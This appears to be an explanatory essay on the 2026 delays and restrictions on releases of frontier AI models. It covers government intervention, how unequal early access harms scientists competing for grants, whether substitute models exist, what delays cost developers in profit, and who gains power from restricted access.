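A company that holds back a product loses sales, so it has a reason to keep the delay short. A government doesn't have that reason, and it may also cause delays it didn't intend. American scientists lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June under an order aimed at foreigners because, as the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) explains, Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign nationals.

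Governments delay other products too. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and most people accept this as part of the market. But a drug regulator works under a law that limits what it can demand. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that when the White House intervened over Mythos, it had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so.

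A White House official told Axios that companies don't need permission to release models, and that the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 would become available to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, so this wait was short. But the June export controls may have made the government's requests hard to refuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* predicts that government involvement will become the norm, citing a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases.

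### Losing ground with the same tools

Users usually keep their existing models. The June withdrawal was an exception, but Hua found no clear loss among software developers who went back to an older model.

Scientists compete for grants, jobs and credit for being first, so those without a new model can become worse off even if their own tools stay the same. Suppose 100 laboratories apply for 20 grants, and each has a 20 percent chance of success. If ten of them get a better model that doubles their chances to 40 percent, they will win four grants on average. The other 90 share the remaining 16, so their chances fall to 17.8 percent. If 40 laboratories get the model, again with a 40 percent chance each, they will win 16 grants on average, and the chances of the other 60 fall to 6.7 percent. Wider access helps the laboratories that gain it but further reduces the chances of those still without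 it.

Something similar happens whenever a rival laboratory buys a better microscope. Other laboratories can then ask for money for the same microscope in their next grant application, but more money won't help them use a model if its vetted programme doesn't accept them.

The size of the disadvantage depends on who has early access. Microsoft and Apple don't compete with university biologists for grants, so giving the first Glasswing partners early access probably disadvantaged biologists very little. Mathematicians had more to lose, because the AI companies themselves used unreleased models to solve famous problems.

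### Can a substitute arrive during a short wait?

Rivals can end a short wait only if they are already developing a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that even a company that instantly knew how to reproduce a rival's innovations would need a new training run, which might take three months. A 63-day wait would end before that run finished. OpenAI could offer GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview because it had started developing the model before the announcement.

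Scientists therefore benefit from having many companies near the frontier. In July, Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot had released competitive, cheaper models within eight days. It suggested that the frontier might eventually have six or more developers instead of two or three.

Cheaper training can increase the number of developers without helping them catch up with the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer, including the leaders, reach a higher level than before. A scientist who needs help with a fixed task, such as classifying images, gains from the access effect and may not care who leads. A scientist competing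 with a better-equipped group also has to worry about what the leading developers can do next.

Even short waits add up if they happen with every model. In another post, Tunguz finds that large improvements at the frontier come about 3.5 months apart. If outsiders waited 63 days for each one, they would have the newest model only about two-fifths of the time.

Repeated waits may also delay progress by more than their length suggests. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait before a company uses each new model for its own research delays superintelligence by 126 days. That result depends on AI speeding up the development of better AI, so it may not apply to chemistry or medicine.

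### A restriction with no end date

The wait for some restricted models may never end. In the spring of 2026, for the article *Too dangerous to release*, Nature asked Anthropic whether the public would ever get a model like Mythos. The company didn't answer, though it had called wide deployment its "eventual goal". OpenAI was also vague about its security models GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only authorised users could get. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, expected Mythos to be the first of a series of restricted models.

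Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, which ended the uncertainty after 63 days for most people, but not for professional biologists. By early December, the company had blocked much of their work in its Fable models for almost six months and had set no date for lifting the block.

If a model is never released, defenders of the market argument can't say that the wait is short. They may be right that some products never go on sale and that customers have no right to complain, but their argument then depends entirely on a substitute becoming available. Nobody has yet shown that an unrestricted model is a good enough substitute for virology and molecular design.

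### Does a delay eat into the developer's profits?

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who called the government's control of releases an informal licensing regime, argues that delays hurt investment as well as users. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from Ball's essay *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. Ball writes that developers spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and earn back a significant part in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens this "narrow window". He adds that investors are funding data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world, not just to 100 companies that the government allows to use it.

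If Ball is right, delaying a model could make scientists wait longer for later models too, because developers would have less money to build them.

Ball had an interest in the question because he was joining OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported his new job on 18 June, eight days before Willison quoted the essay. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his starting date as 6 July. His argument is still worth testing against OpenAI's finances.

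*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. The computing needed to serve customers cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion before staff, marketing and other costs. That was about 40 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. This fits Ball's claim that developers recover a significant part of their costs in the first few months. OpenAI's lead was also short, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

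These figures also give a rough estimate of what a delay costs. A gross profit of $2 billion over 18 weeks is about $110 million a week. If a rival's launch ends the window on a fixed date, a nine-week delay would remove half of it and cost the developer about $1 billion. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the $2 billion came from all of OpenAI's products and customers keep paying for older models while they wait for a new one.

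The estimate depends heavily on profit margins. Sevilla and colleagues' figure of about 30 percent includes the cost of serving free users. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate of more than 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. At a 70 percent margin, OpenAI would have made $4.2 billion in GPT-5's four months, still less than the $5 billion it had spent.

By autumn 2026, competition had made the window look even narrower. xAI launched Grok 4.7 at an attractive price on 21 September, and Mills reports that new models from rivals erased much of the advantage within 24 hours. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. Tunguz adds that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 percent. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight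 models hold down other companies' prices even if few customers switch to them.

This competition supports Ball's description of the market but weakens his conclusion about delays. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, no matter how quickly developers release their models. They expect developers to earn lasting profits from products built on the models, such as programming tools and AI assistants for whole companies. Those products keep selling while a developer holds back its newest model. Lower prices can also bring in more business. Mills cites a report by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that total spending on AI was rising as prices fell.

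The effect on profits also depends on whether one company waits or all of them do. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Reece (2026), writing on his personal blog, thought the June restrictions had cut Anthropic's perceived lead by a couple of weeks. If every company delays every model by nine weeks, each model's successor is also nine weeks late, so each model has the same amount of time to earn money. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that slower progress would even help the leading companies by giving them time to deal with problems that rapid progress has caused.

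Ball's argument is strongest for models that stay restricted. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. A market of that size could not support the data centres that companies are building for customers around the world.

### Who gains power?

The argument so far covers what each user loses by waiting, but not what people with early access gain. The Stimson Center's essay warns that restricted releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and US government agencies. It also notes that the government tightened its control soon after a public clash with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so people had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive.

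Foreign scientists are in a weaker position than Americans because they have less influence over the officials who can cut them off. The essay predicts that some countries will respond by adopting Chinese models. Their scientists would then have another supplier, but would still depend on decisions made abroad unless they could run the models themselves.

Early access can also lead to more early access. A company that gets a strong model first can improve its products and become more important to the economy, which makes it an obvious choice for the next restricted release. A small university group has no similar way to prove it is trustworthy. Scientists without early access also find it hard to challenge the restrictions. Nature notes that researchers without Mythos could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were well founded.

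Open release also affects power, because it strengthens attackers along with everyone else. The Stimson Center's essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It mainly opposes making such restrictions permanent, and favors government spending on systems that can withstand attacks instead.

Critics disagree about who can be trusted with the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals for regulating the industry all benefit Anthropic. Karpf doesn't think companies will accept serious oversight unless the government forces them to. Transformer's article opposes both leaving the decision to companies alone and improvised orders from the White House. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would answer part of both objections, but it could still favour large companies, which can more easily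 afford the lawyers and security staff needed to comply.

### Four questions to ask about a delay

Four questions help to show whether a particular delay is an ordinary market matter:

- **How long is it?** A wait of two weeks with a known end date is easy to plan around. An open-ended restriction is not.
- **Does a substitute exist?** It has to be good enough for the user's own task, allow the work and be affordable.
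- **Whom does it exclude, and on what ground?** A high price or a published safety requirement is familiar from other markets. An undisclosed list of approved customers is not.
- **Can the user make up the loss later?** A team can analyse an old archive next month, but it can't reopen a grant competition or treat a patient who has died.

The answers for four of the delays in 2026 differ widely:

| Delay | Length | Substitute | Excluded users and ground | Can they make up the loss? |
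|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 days | Other frontier models for most work | Everyone outside a vetted group, because of possible misuse | Usually |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 from 1 July | Customers without government clearance, with no published criteria | Usually |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 63 days | GPT-5.5 after 16 days for many tasks, but not for building exploits | Organisations that Anthropic had not chosen as defenders | Usually in science, less often in security |
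| Biology block on Fable models | Since 9 June, with no end date | None shown to be good enough for virology or molecular design | Biologists without approval, because of possible misuse | Often not, if rivals have access |

The question about substitutes usually matters most. A programmer with an equally good model loses almost nothing, however long the delay or unfair the selection. For a virologist without a substitute, the seriousness of the loss depends on the answers to the other three questions. If Anthropic announced when the delay would end, the virologist could plan other work until then. If it opened its programme to independent scientists, the virologist might not have to wait.
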